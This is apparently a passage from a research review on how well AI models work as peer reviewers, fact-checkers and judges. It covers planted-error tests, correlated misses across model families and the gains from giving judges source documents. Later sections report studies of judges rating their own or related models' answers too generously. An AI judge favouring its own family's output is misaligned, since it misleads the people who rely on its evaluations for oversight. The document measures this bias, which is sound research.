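*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) is the strongest reply to the sceptics. Litvak planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers and gave the papers to Claude, GPT and Gemini models and to two commercial reviewing tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3. The models found nearly all of the first set of errors, so Litvak made the later ones subtler. Some were altered statements and others were deletions, such as removing a sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

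The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, found 71 of the 100 errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 60, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 42, and the weakest system, Reviewer3, found 30. Together, the Claude, GPT and Gemini models found 91, and all the systems found 93. Running the same model three times revealed no additional errors, so the improvement came from using different models.

It is unclear how much of the result came from using different families. The pool included several versions of Claude and GPT, and Litvak did not compare a mixed pool with an equally large one from a single family. Another language model decided whether each finding matched a planted error, and a person only spot-checked its decisions, so differences of a few errors between systems mean little.

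All seven errors that no system found were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements about preregistration (publishing the analysis plan in advance) and about whether the authors had reported all their measures. A careful reviewer would ask about both. An omission leaves a critic no false sentence to check, and no family in the test was good at noticing one. The equivalent in a debate would be a debater who cites a study accurately but leaves out that later researchers failed to replicate it.

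The seven errors that the pool missed are also evidence that some errors were hard for every system. The eleven systems in Litvak's main results missed between 29 and 70 errors each. If their misses had been independent, the chance that all eleven would miss a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500, and the pool would almost certainly have found all 100.

### Weaknesses that only people raised

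Planted errors include only those the experimenter thought of, so another test is whether models raise the faults that human reviewers noticed. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes a study by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues, submitted on December 3, in which eight models from different families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen, reviewed 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences. According to Newsroom America, between 33% and 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had identified appeared in none of the eight models' reviews.

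The panel's ratings agreed with independent human ratings about as well as ratings from 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would. When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together, which made the panel look more certain, but they moved no closer to the human ratings.

A weakness that only a human reviewer raised may not be a factual error, since reviewers also criticize a paper's novelty and clarity, and some of their criticisms are wrong. Human reviewers also tend to raise different points from one another. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists assess 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. A second human reviewer made only 26% of the criticisms that the first had made, and a single AI reviewer made 27%. Three AI reviewers from different families, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and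 Gemini 3.0 Pro, together made 46%.

The AI reviewers also repeated one another's criticisms. When Kim, Yoon and colleagues paired each criticism by one AI reviewer with each criticism by another, 21% of the pairs made the same point, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. These figures exaggerate the difference, because the models could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviewers made nearly nine on average. If two reviewers have two criticisms in common, 12.5% of the pairs match when each reviewer makes four criticisms (2 of 16), but only 2.5% match when each makes nine (2 of 81).

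On some tasks, all the models miss nearly everything that people notice. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), three AI reviewers checked changes to the instruction files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. They raised 3.9%, 3.2% and 1.3% of the 1,912 concerns that human reviewers had raised. The three mostly found different concerns, but even combined they raised only 6.9%. Many of the concerns were about whether a rule was missing or unnecessary, and judging that is further from fact-checking than finding a planted error in a psychology paper.

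### Voting and pooling

Kohli's panel gained almost nothing over its best judge, while Litvak's systems together found 22 more errors than the best single system. The two results are compatible because the studies combined the models differently. Kohli took a majority vote, and Litvak counted an error as found if any system had flagged it.

Suppose three critics from different families read the transcript from the earlier example, which has 8 false claims among 40. Each critic finds six of the errors and raises four false alarms. All three find the same five errors, and each also finds one that the other two miss. They share one false alarm, and the other nine are all different.

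| | One critic | Majority vote of three | All flags pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found, out of 8 | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| False alarms, out of 32 true claims | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| Precision of flags | 60% | 83% | 44% |

Any two of these critics miss one error in common, which is twice what chance would produce. The vote finds fewer errors than a single critic because each critic finds one error that the other two miss, and they outvote it. Pooling keeps all three of those errors. Adding a critic never reduces the number of errors a pool finds, and increases it whenever the new critic finds an error that all the others missed, even if its misses are highly correlated with theirs.

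Pooling also keeps all the false alarms. In the example, 10 of the 18 flags in the pooled list are wrong. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so we don't know how many came with the 93 errors found. The eleven systems in the main results together produced 3,641 findings. Many must be duplicates, and some probably describe real faults that the papers had before Litvak altered them, but a reader would have to sort through them all to benefit from the pool.

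Kim, Yoon and colleagues did measure correctness, and their results are fairly favourable to pooling. The scientists judged 86% of GPT-5.2's criticisms correct, 84% of Claude's and 82% of Gemini's, compared with 92% for the human reviewer they rated best on each paper. Criticisms that no human had raised were correct 82% of the time, almost as often as those a human had also raised. However, each model could search the web, read the papers' code and choose its best five points. A critic told to list every error it can find may be less selective.

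Results were much less consistent in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026), which had four models review 200 articles published in leading journals. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles, and another did so for all of them. When Hamroun planted a serious flaw in each article, the models' detection rates ranged from 17% to 60.5%. Published papers have real faults, so a harsh recommendation is not necessarily a false alarm. But giving every paper the same recommendation cannot help anyone tell a sound paper from a flawed one, even if it comes from a model in another family.

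## The view that access to sources matters more than the choice of family

If no model on a panel learned how long a baseball player's suspension lasted, the panel will not know the length even if its models come from different families. On this view, someone setting up a check should give the critic the right document before considering which company's model to use.

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, describe two ways a judge working from memory can fail. It may lack information about a recent event, an obscure person or a specialised subject, or it may have the information and still give a confident wrong verdict. The verdict gives the reader no sign of either failure. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) adds that such a judge may penalise a valid answer merely because it is unfamiliar, so relying on memory can cause false alarms as well as missed errors.

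### Three judges without a source

In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) tested small judges from three families: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. They took true claims from FEVER, a dataset of short claims paired with evidence from Wikipedia, and made false copies by changing a number or a name. The film *Pacific Rim* came out on July 12, 2013, but one false copy gave the date as July 14. In another, Elton John replaced Bruce Springsteen as the winner of a music charity's award. For each type of change, there were 300 true and 300 false claims. The judges saw only the claim and answered "true" or "false".

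The first of the study's two measures is the correlation of missed errors, which is the *r* in the earlier formula for errors that both critics miss. Zhou and Lin averaged it over the three pairs of judges.

The second measure, which they call false-consensus lift, compares how often all three judges accept a false claim with how often independent judges would. If the judges individually accept shares *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃ of the false claims, and all three accept a share *m*₁₂₃, then:

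lift = *m*₁₂₃ / (*m*₁*m*₂*m*₃)

In an invented example, three judges each accept 40% of the false claims. If their errors were independent, all three would accept the same false claim 6.4% of the time. If they actually do so 19.2% of the time, the lift, which is the observed rate divided by the expected rate, is 3.

| | Changed number | Changed name |
|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation of missed errors | 0.402 | 0.368 |
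| False claims used to calculate lift | 214 | 286 |
| Accepted by all three judges | 34 | 9 |
| Expected from independent judges | about 11 | about 0.5 |
| Lift | 3.13 | 18.13 |

The judges rarely missed changed names. If their misses had been independent, they would almost never have missed the same one, so nine shared misses were enough to produce a high lift. The higher lift for changed names therefore does not mean that the panel did worse on them.

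The correlations cover all 300 false claims of each type, but the lifts cover only those that GPT-4o rejected. Zhou and Lin used this filter because claims that are hard for any model could lead judges to miss the same errors. Without the filter, the lifts were 2.69 and 13.19, so the filter did not create the effect.

### The same judges with a source

Zhou and Lin then gave the same judges the original evidence and asked whether each claim was fully consistent with it. The panel's majority classified every claim of both types correctly, so the number of false claims that all three accepted fell to zero. Without the evidence, the majority had accepted 43% of the false claims with a changed number and only 58% of the true ones, which is little better than guessing.

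This was an easy test, because each false claim differed from its source by a single number or name. SciFact, a set of scientific claims paired with published abstracts, is harder because nobody made the false claims by editing the abstracts. Without a source, the three judges unanimously accepted 10 of its 190 false claims, and individual judges accepted between 10% and 43%. With the full abstract, they accepted none unanimously, and individual judges accepted between 2% and 6%. The share of true claims they accepted rose from 60% to 79% on average, so they still wrongly flagged about a fifth of them.

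Larger models did not remove the need for a source. Zhou and Lin repeated the SciFact test with Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and Gemma-2-27B. Without sources, the larger panel's majority accepted more of the true claims than the smaller panel's (139 of 190, compared with 113), but all three judges accepted 21 false claims, about twice as many as with the smaller panel. The judges then rechecked every claim the majority had accepted, using the abstract, and accepted only two false claims.

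These experiments show that models from three families can share many errors about simple facts, and that access to a good source removes most of those errors. They do not measure the effect of changing the model family, because they had no single-family panel for comparison and the judges checked edited or human-written claims rather than another model's answers.

A source can also distract a judge. Zhou and Lin wrote self-contradictory claims, which a careful reader could reject without looking anything up. The majority accepted about 1% of these without a source but 14% with one, apparently because the judges compared the claim with the source and overlooked the contradiction. A critic checking a debate against documents could similarly miss that a debater's second speech contradicts the first.

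### Mistakes that nobody disputes

Looking up every claim takes a lot of work, so a natural shortcut is to look up only the claims on which the judges disagree. This misses any false claim that all the judges accept, because it is never checked. In Zhou and Lin's test on changed numbers, checking disagreements reduced the share of false claims accepted from 42.7% to 20.1%. The remaining 20.1% were the false claims that all three judges had accepted.

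Checking every claim that the majority accepted reduced the share to zero and took only 8% more model calls than checking the disagreements. But the panel never checked the claims that the majority rejected, so it still accepted only 58% of the true claims, compared with 76% when it checked disagreements. Checking everything was the only method that avoided both kinds of mistake, and it took about twice as many calls.

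Letting a single judge search only when it is unsure has a similar weakness, because it never checks the mistakes it is confident about. Badshah and colleagues reduce this problem by using questions with known answers to set confidence thresholds. Their judge answers from memory if it is confident enough, searches the web if it is not, and declines to give a verdict if it remains unsure. The user chooses an acceptable error rate for the verdicts it gives. With a rate of 20%, Qwen3-14B could settle about 45% of the questions in one trivia dataset without searching. The method assumes that new questions resemble those used to set the thresholds, which would be hard to ensure for debates on varied motions.

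### Changing the judge or adding the document

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, compared the two remedies more directly. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged 1,100 claims, with and without the document that each claim was supposed to reflect. The study scored them on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad claims flagged and the share of good claims left alone. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure.

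The three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Access to the document therefore made much more difference than the choice of judge, even though Opus cost 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini.

The comparison favours access to sources because the labels were based on whether the document supported the claim. A judge that has not seen the document has to guess what it says. In one of the study's examples, an assistant was asked the cost of adding a second floor to a house and replied that its sources did not say, but one of them gave a price per square foot. The reply looks careful, and a judge would have to see that source to know the reply is wrong, however much it knew about building costs.

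Much of the benefit came from fewer false alarms. When Gemini judged news summaries without the article, it flagged 93% of the sentences with errors but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged only 31% of the correct sentences and found slightly fewer errors. Judged by the number of flags, the summaries would have looked much worse without the article.

Seeing the question may contribute to such false alarms. In a test on questions with a single right answer, Gemini, working without a source, rejected 54% of the correct answers when it saw the question and 20% when it saw only the answer. Kumar and colleagues suggest that Gemini formed its own answer when it saw the question and held the other model to it. This explanation is tentative because the two prompts also differed in wording.

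### More discussion of the same evidence

If the problem is a lack of evidence, debate between critics should help little unless one of them brings new evidence. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, had three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat decide whether a supplied text supported a claim. One copy acted as a sceptic, one as an advocate and one as a subject expert. They argued for two rounds, and a fixed rule based mainly on majority vote combined their verdicts.

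Ji compared this panel with a single GPT-5 mini on six benchmarks. The panel's accuracy was 8.5 points higher on VitaminC, which tests subtle changes to facts from Wikipedia, and 4.4 points lower on SciFact. The panel had a small but reliable gain on one other benchmark and showed no clear difference on the remaining three.

Ji concludes that the debate mostly made the panel stricter or more lenient, without adding evidence. On RAGTruth, a set of AI answers written from retrieved passages, the panel caught 10.7 percentage points more of the unsupported answers but accepted 6.7 points fewer of the supported ones. Second-round arguments were usually close in content to those of the first round. The advocate and the expert made largely the same mistakes, with an error correlation of 0.86. Rewriting the agents' instructions helped little, and 49 of 120 test items stayed wrong under all eight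 versions.

The gain on VitaminC is harder to explain as leniency. The panel accepted 76% of the supported claims, compared with 58% for the single judge, and caught almost as many of the unsupported ones. But the panel used a different model than the single judge. When Ji used a stronger reasoning model as the single judge, the panel was 1.3 points less accurate than the judge. We therefore can't tell from the accuracy differences what the debate itself contributed. The experiment also doesn't rule out a benefit from mixing families, since all three agents were the same model. Ji suggests trying different models, or giving each agent different evidence.

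### When the critic has to find the source

In most of these tests, the researchers gave the judge the right document, but a critic checking a debate usually has to find it. Zhou and Lin tested searching for evidence on SciFact with a deliberately weak search that used BM25, a standard method that ranks text by the words it shares with the claim. Even when the search returned three sentences, it found relevant evidence for only 44% of the false claims. The judges then used the results to recheck the claims they had accepted from memory.

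| What the judges saw when rechecking | False claims accepted | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No recheck | 21.1% | 59.5% |
| The right abstract | 1.6% | 50.5% |
| One sentence from the search | 1.6% | 29.5% |
| Three sentences from the search | 2.1% | 32.6% |

With three sentences from the weak search, the judges accepted only about 5% of the false claims, even when the search had found nothing relevant. They seem to have rejected claims by default when the text did not confirm them. This explains why the weak search appears to catch false claims as well as the right abstract does, and why the judges rejected so many true ones. A critic like this would miss few errors in a debate, but many of the claims it flagged would be true.

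A plausible but irrelevant document can be worse than none. When Kumar and colleagues gave Gemini a document belonging to a different question, false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer, compared with 7.5 when it had the right document. Open web search had a milder effect in *CaseFacts* (2026), a benchmark of legal claims, lowering the accuracy of a model's verdicts from 60.0% to 57.4% and leading it to worse evidence.

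In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested how a model's accuracy changes when evidence is harder to find. A Qwen model with 9 billion parameters judged 293 claims twice. The first time, it searched small collections containing only evidence that human annotators had selected. The second time, it searched all of Wikipedia or, for claims taken from real life, hundreds of archived web pages per claim. Its accuracy fell from 81% to 62% on FEVER, from 74% to 57% on a harder version of FEVER, and from 65% to 36% on the real-life claims.

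On the Wikipedia claims, the model's errors came mostly from overconfidence. It was right about 101 of the 128 claims that had evidence, whichever collection it searched. But on the 65 claims for which the correct verdict was "not enough information", its correct verdicts fell from 49 to 14 when it searched the full Wikipedia, which nearly always contained something on the subject that the model took as proof that the claim was true or false. On the real-life claims, the search often failed to find the pages that the human annotators had cited, and many of those pages were missing from the archive.

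More searching did not clearly help. An agent that chose its own searches made 8 to 11 model calls per claim, compared with about one for a single search. It scored higher on two of the three sets and lower on the third, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Finding the evidence also did not guarantee a correct verdict. With the small collections, the judge had the complete evidence in 56 of the 62 mistakes on claims that had evidence. One false claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge read the right sentence and reasoned that the claim was false, but entered "supported" as its verdict. Some of the other mistakes occurred because automatic rules meant to block unsupported verdicts overrode the judge's correct ones.

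Judges can differ widely in accuracy even when they have the same evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten judges from eight families identical evidence, and their accuracy on the real-life claims ranged from 48% to 72%, a far wider spread than Kumar and colleagues found among three judges. The three Qwen models scored highest, but Pavlíček's team had built their system around a Qwen model and developed it on these same claims. Answering "refuted" every time would have scored 66%, only six points below the best judge.

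### Searching critics compared with human fact-checkers

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 models' ratings of political claims with those of PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation that uses a six-point scale. Working from memory, the standard models had macro-F1 scores of only about 0.1 to 0.3. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and that of its smaller version by 0.35, but the Gemini models did worse with search. They almost never cited a page, so they may have made little use of it.

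The GPT models' improvement probably overstates what search would do for a new claim. In nearly half of their answers, they linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim, which contains the verdict they were supposed to predict. DeVerna and colleagues also gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's articles, which raised the best score to 0.90. Each summary ended with the verdict, so this result shows that a model can match a claim to an existing fact-check and repeat its conclusion. A debater's claim will often have no fact-check to match. The models date from early 2025, and current ones may search much better.

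People already use searching critics on a large scale. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected 1.67 million requests from users of the social network X asking the chatbots Grok and Perplexity to check a post. Grok's ratings agreed with those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while human fact-checkers agreed with one another somewhat more often, 64.0% of the time. These agreement rates don't separate missed errors from false alarms, so they are little help in judging how far to trust a flag.

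Two smaller studies come closer to measuring that, though in both the model judged evidence supplied to it. In *Generative AI Steering and Human Authoring* (2026), two experts on computer networking reviewed 60 verdicts by an AI fact-checker. Its "supported" verdicts had a precision of 0.91, but its "contradicted" verdicts, which are equivalent to a critic's flags, had a precision of only 0.68. It made some of its mistakes by overlooking evidence worded differently from the claim. These figures are rough because there were only 15 verdicts of each kind. The study did not measure recall.

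*Beyond fabrication* (2026) tested whether a model could tell which numerical claims in AI-written papers were traceable to the evidence. Given the same evidence as the human annotators, the model accepted 97% of the traceable claims, and about 89% of the claims it accepted were traceable. That would make it a useful first filter, but its agreement with the human labels was only 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two human annotators scored at least 0.89 with each other.

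### Claims that no single source settles

Sometimes nobody has yet written the source a critic needs. *Fact-check?* (2026) looked at 29,294 posts on X that users had asked Grok about, and 84.4% of them had no Community Note, which is a correction or comment that other users write and rate. When X did display a note, it typically appeared more than seven hours after the first question to Grok, which usually replied within about a minute. A post without a note may still be easy to check against a newspaper or an official statistic, but the critic has to find and interpret that evidence without a human verdict to follow.

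Claims in policy debates are also hard to judge because good sources can disagree. Suppose a debater says that raising the minimum wage reduces employment. One study finds job losses among teenagers, another finds no effect across a whole state, and a third finds that the effect depends on the size of the increase. A critic that retrieves only the second study will mark the claim as false, while a critic from the same family that retrieves the first will accept it. They would disagree because their searches returned different studies.

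For some claims, the best verdict may be that the evidence conflicts, and automated fact-checkers are poor at recognising this. Pavlíček and colleagues report that in a recent competition on real-life claims, no system scored above 0.1 on those with conflicting or insufficient evidence. A critic that can only answer "true" or "false" cannot give the right verdict on these claims.

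## Whether judges go easier on their own family

A judge that has the right document can still favour its own family, so Mazur's debate panels exclude the debaters' families where possible. *Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own output higher than it deserves. *Same-family preference* is the same tendency towards output from other models in the judge's family.

Both definitions depend on how good the output really is, which cannot be determined from a judge's ratings alone. Suppose a GPT judge prefers GPT's answers to Llama's in 70 of 100 comparisons. That total is fair if GPT's answers really are better in 70 of them, but 15 too high if they are better in only 55. Researchers therefore need a separate measure of quality, and their results depend heavily on which one they choose.

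### Adding a second opinion on quality

Much of this research goes back to *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), in which Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng had language models judge summaries of news articles. Models that were better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more, which suggested that a judge might identify its own writing and reward it. Later researchers objected that a model should prefer its own summaries if they are better than other models'.

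Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, estimated answer quality from the combined verdicts of three other models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, which they call *gold judgments*. They measure a judge's self-preference as the share of comparisons it awards to itself minus the share that the gold judgments award to it. In one test, Qwen2.5-72B compared its own answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B and awarded itself 52.3% of the wins. The gold judgments awarded it 54.5%, so by this measure Qwen slightly underrated its own answers. Comparing Qwen's verdicts with Llama's would instead have suggested a slight bias in Qwen's own favor, because Llama awarded Qwen only 50.0%.

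Some small models were strongly biased toward themselves. A Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters overrated itself by 41.7 points, compared with 2.1 points for one with 14 billion. Part of the bias came from style. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in the same style, the amount by which a small Llama model overrated itself fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points.

In a check of 100 comparisons, one model received 66% of the wins under the gold judgments and 63% under human judgments, so a bias of two or three points is within the method's error. Gold judgments are also a poor standard for factual accuracy. If the three models share a misconception with the judge, they may prefer the answer that repeats it, and the judge's preference for that answer will look unbiased.

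Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings instead. Nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts, and all nine then rated the answers on six qualities. Three trained annotators rated each answer on the same scales. In simplified form, the study fitted this equation to the ratings:

judge's rating = judge's leniency + *b* × human rating + own-answer bonus + family bonus

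Here *b* measures how closely the judge follows the human ratings. The own-answer bonus applies only to the judge's own answers, and the family bonus only to answers from other models in its family. The leniency term applies to everything the judge rates, so a judge that is generous to all models does not count as biased.

Claude and GPT judges rated models from their own family more generously, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also rated their own answers more generously. These effects were small, but so were the differences between the best models. The boost a judge gave its own answers was about as large as the 0.02 gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, on a scale where most average ratings fell between 0.9 and 1.

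One of the six qualities was whether an answer was factually accurate and addressed the question. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers more on this quality than on the others, so self-preference is not limited to style. But the result depends on the annotators being right. If they mark down a claim that is true but obscure, the model that wrote it will look biased for correctly rating it as accurate.

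### Questions with a right answer

Questions with known answers avoid this difficulty. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models. The questions covered mathematics, programming and factual knowledge, with the factual questions taken from a multiple-choice set called MMLU. Stronger models preferred their own answers more often, and they were usually right to. When only one of the two answers was correct and the largest Qwen and Llama judges chose their own, they were right in 81% to 89% of cases on programming and MMLU, and in over 95% on mathematics.

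The same judges often chose their own wrong answers over correct ones. When Qwen2.5-72B had answered an MMLU question wrongly and the other model had answered it correctly, Qwen chose its own answer 73% of the time.

That figure isn't clear evidence of favouritism, because Qwen had already shown that it did not know the answers to these questions and might have chosen the same wrong answers whoever had written them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measuring how much the judge's vote changed. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62.0% of being the better one, compared with 42.7% for other models' wrong answers. Only the difference of 19.3 points can count as self-preference.

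Roytburg and colleagues applied this test to the designs of four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons, and 89.6% of the apparent self-preference disappeared. The effect reversed on the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had used, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were more likely to choose another model's inferior summary than an inferior one of their own.

More of the effect survived on factual questions. On mathematics it shrank by almost 99% on average, but on MMLU it remained statistically significant for 7 of the 11 judges. It also remained for all three judges on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, where it was between 9 and 12 points. (On TruthfulQA, other language models decided which answer was better, so the MMLU result is firmer.)

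A judge might favour its own wrong answer over another model's because the two answers make different mistakes and it accepts only its own as correct. Roytburg and colleagues tested this by comparing the judge's wrong answers only with other models' answers that made the same mistake. The results were similar, though less precise. Some judges therefore seem to prefer their own version of a false answer to another model's.

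The two studies conflict on whether reasoning before a verdict makes judges fairer. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that reasoning made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers, although it helped less on MMLU than on mathematics. With the control for authorship, Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit, and the Qwen judges' self-preference tended to rise. Both studies tested how judges treat their own answers, so it remains unclear how they treat answers from other models in their family.

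### Four families judging one another

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured same-family preference directly, using open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families. They designed the study so that no judge rated its own answers. For each of 194 open-ended prompts, a judge from each family compared the answers from every pair of families. Each judge made every comparison twice, with the answers in the opposite order the second time. Four families make six pairs, so the number of judgments was:

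194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges = 9,312

A judge's *support* for a family is the average score it gives that family's answers, with 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. If the judge picks a different winner when the order changes, both answers get 0.5.

A judge may support its own family more than the other three because that family's answers are better, so the difference in support is a poor measure of bias. The Qwen judge gave Qwen 62.0% and the other families 46.0% on average, while the Yi judge gave Yi slightly less than the others, which makes the Qwen judge look heavily biased and the Yi judge look fair. But the other judges also gave Qwen the most support and Yi the least, so Qwen's answers were probably better. Across the four families, the difference in support had a correlation of 0.95 with the strength of the family's answers.

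Awuni and colleagues therefore compare different judges' support for the same family. Yi received 42.1% support on average from the other three judges and 49.7% from the Yi judge. The Yi judge did favor its own family, but the weakness of Yi's answers had hidden this.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Same judge's support for the other families | Difference within one judge | Other judges' support for this family | Difference between judges |
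|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 46.0% | +16.0 | 54.4% | +7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 48.6% | +5.6 | 50.9% | +3.4 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 48.6% | +5.7 | 45.9% | +8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 50.1% | −0.4 | 42.1% | +7.6 |

(Llama's last figure differs from the subtraction by 0.1 because of rounding.)

The reason the second comparison works is clearer in algebra. A judge's support for a family is:

support = 0.5 + *s* + *k*

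Here *s* is the effect of the family's strength, which is the same for every judge, and *k* is the extra support that this particular judge gives that family. Support above 0.5 for one family has to come from another, so the four values of *s* add up to zero and the other three families average −*s*/3. The values of *k* add up to zero in the same way, both across the families one judge rates and across the judges that rate one family. The two comparisons therefore give:

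within one judge: (*s* + *k*) + (*s* + *k*)/3 = 4/3 × (*s* + *k*)

between judges: *k* + *k*/3 = 4/3 × *k*

The first mixes strength with favouritism. In the second, *s* cancels out.

All four families received more support from their own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points (6.7 on average). This advantage no longer rose with the strength of the family's answers. Awuni and colleagues also had people compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. Accounting for the human verdicts did not reduce the effect, although the two annotators the researchers kept agreed on only 266 pairs.

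The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The average lift fell to 3.7 points without the Qwen judge, and it ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points across 72 alternative analyses of the data.

Swapping the order of the answers also changed the judges' pick in 55.4% of cases, and in 78.8% for the Gemma judge. Counting these cases as ties prevents a preference for the first answer from looking like favouritism, but it also hides any real favouritism in them. The average lift in the remaining cases was 21.1 points, which is hard to interpret because some judges contributed far more of those cases than others.

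Judges may go easier on relatives partly because their text is familiar. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and those probabilities are higher when the text resembles what the model would have written. In a typical answer from a relative, the judge gave each token a probability of about 50%, compared with about 25% in an answer from another family. When Awuni and colleagues added this measure to their statistical model, the estimated effect of family fell by 61% but remained statistically significant.

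This does not prove that familiarity causes the preference, because shared training could make two models write alike and also give them the same idea of a good answer. Either way, the effect is the same for someone using the judge. A panel in which one judge was related to one of the two candidates reached a different result from a panel of all four families in 18.5% of comparisons.

### Judging with a source or a reference answer

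The prompts in that study were open-ended, so judges could legitimately prefer different answers. Preference matters less when a judge checks a claim against a document. FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that Google DeepMind released in December 2024, uses Gemini, GPT and Claude judges, which all see the document the answer should rely on. Averaging their scores reduces favouritism but does not remove it. If each judge gave models from its own family 6 extra points, the average score of a Gemini, GPT or Claude model would rise by 2 points, while a Llama model's would not change.

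Several recent benchmarks check for favouritism by replacing the judge with one from another family. One is *MemLens* (2026), which tests how well models remember long histories of text and images. A Qwen judge was more lenient than a GPT judge by 3.0 percentage points on answers from Qwen models and 2.7 points on other answers, so only the difference of about 0.3 points could be favouritism. On answers that people had also labelled, the Qwen judge's missed errors depended on the type of question, not on which model had answered.

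In *Taking the PULSE of Enterprise Workflows* (2026), judges compared models' answers about the state of a project with reference answers. Answers from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 12.2 points higher than GPT's under a Claude judge. The lead was larger under a GPT judge, the opposite of what we would expect if judges went easier on their own family.

*JANUS* (2026) measures how far models slant true facts to suit a goal. Replacing a Qwen judge with a Llama judge raised the measured slant of Qwen's text by 0.109 and that of Llama's text by 0.081. Favouritism would produce a difference in this direction, but a difference of 0.028 could easily be due to chance. The result is also weak evidence that the judges were fair, because the margin of error includes a difference of 0.096, about half the slant the Qwen judge found in Qwen's text.

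If a second judge produces the same ranking, that does not rule out the first judge favouring its own family when that family wrote all the answers. For *User as Code* (2026), Claude regraded 7,700 answers that a Gemini judge had already graded, and the ranking of the seven systems stayed the same. Gemini had written the answers for all seven, so if the Gemini judge had favoured Gemini's writing, it would have raised every system's score and could have left the ranking unchanged.

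In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) studied the task closest to a critic's job. They planted 357 errors in 30 scientific papers and gave the papers to twelve AI reviewing systems. A Claude, a GPT and a Gemini judge then voted on whether each review had identified each error. All three agreed in 93.5% of the 4,084 decisions. A single judge that favoured a related reviewer could change the outcome only when the other two judges disagreed, so such favouritism could have decided at most 6.5% of these votes.

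A single Claude judge then rechecked the uncertain cases, which gave it more influence, but it reversed only 2.7% of all verdicts. Differences between reviewers were much larger. Given the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%, a gap too wide for one judge's favouritism to have produced. The judges also had an easier task than a critic in a debate, because they had a description of each planted error and only had to look for it in the review.

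Judges from different families can also agree closely when they rate quality. In *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), three judges rated how well 25 models supported people in a suicidal crisis. Clinicians had written an average of about ten criteria for each conversation, and the judges marked whether a reply met each criterion. A second panel of entirely different judges ranked the models almost identically (correlation 0.996). Llama 4 Maverick came last even though it was one of the judges on the first panel.

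The models' scores ranged from 41% to 88%, so a bias of a few points could have gone unnoticed. Even so, the result suggests that the form of the question may matter as much as its subject. A judge has less room for favouritism when deciding whether a reply mentions a crisis service than when deciding which of two replies is better.

### Whether more capable judges are fairer

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on pairs of equally good answers. They treated two answers as equal if their average scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by no more than 0.25 on a ten-point scale. They showed each pair in both orders, counted how often a model chose its own answer both times, and subtracted how often it chose a given answer both times when neither was its own.

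Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no reliable bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, had the largest self-preference, at 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score, at −22.9 points, which means it judged its own answers much more harshly than others of similar quality.

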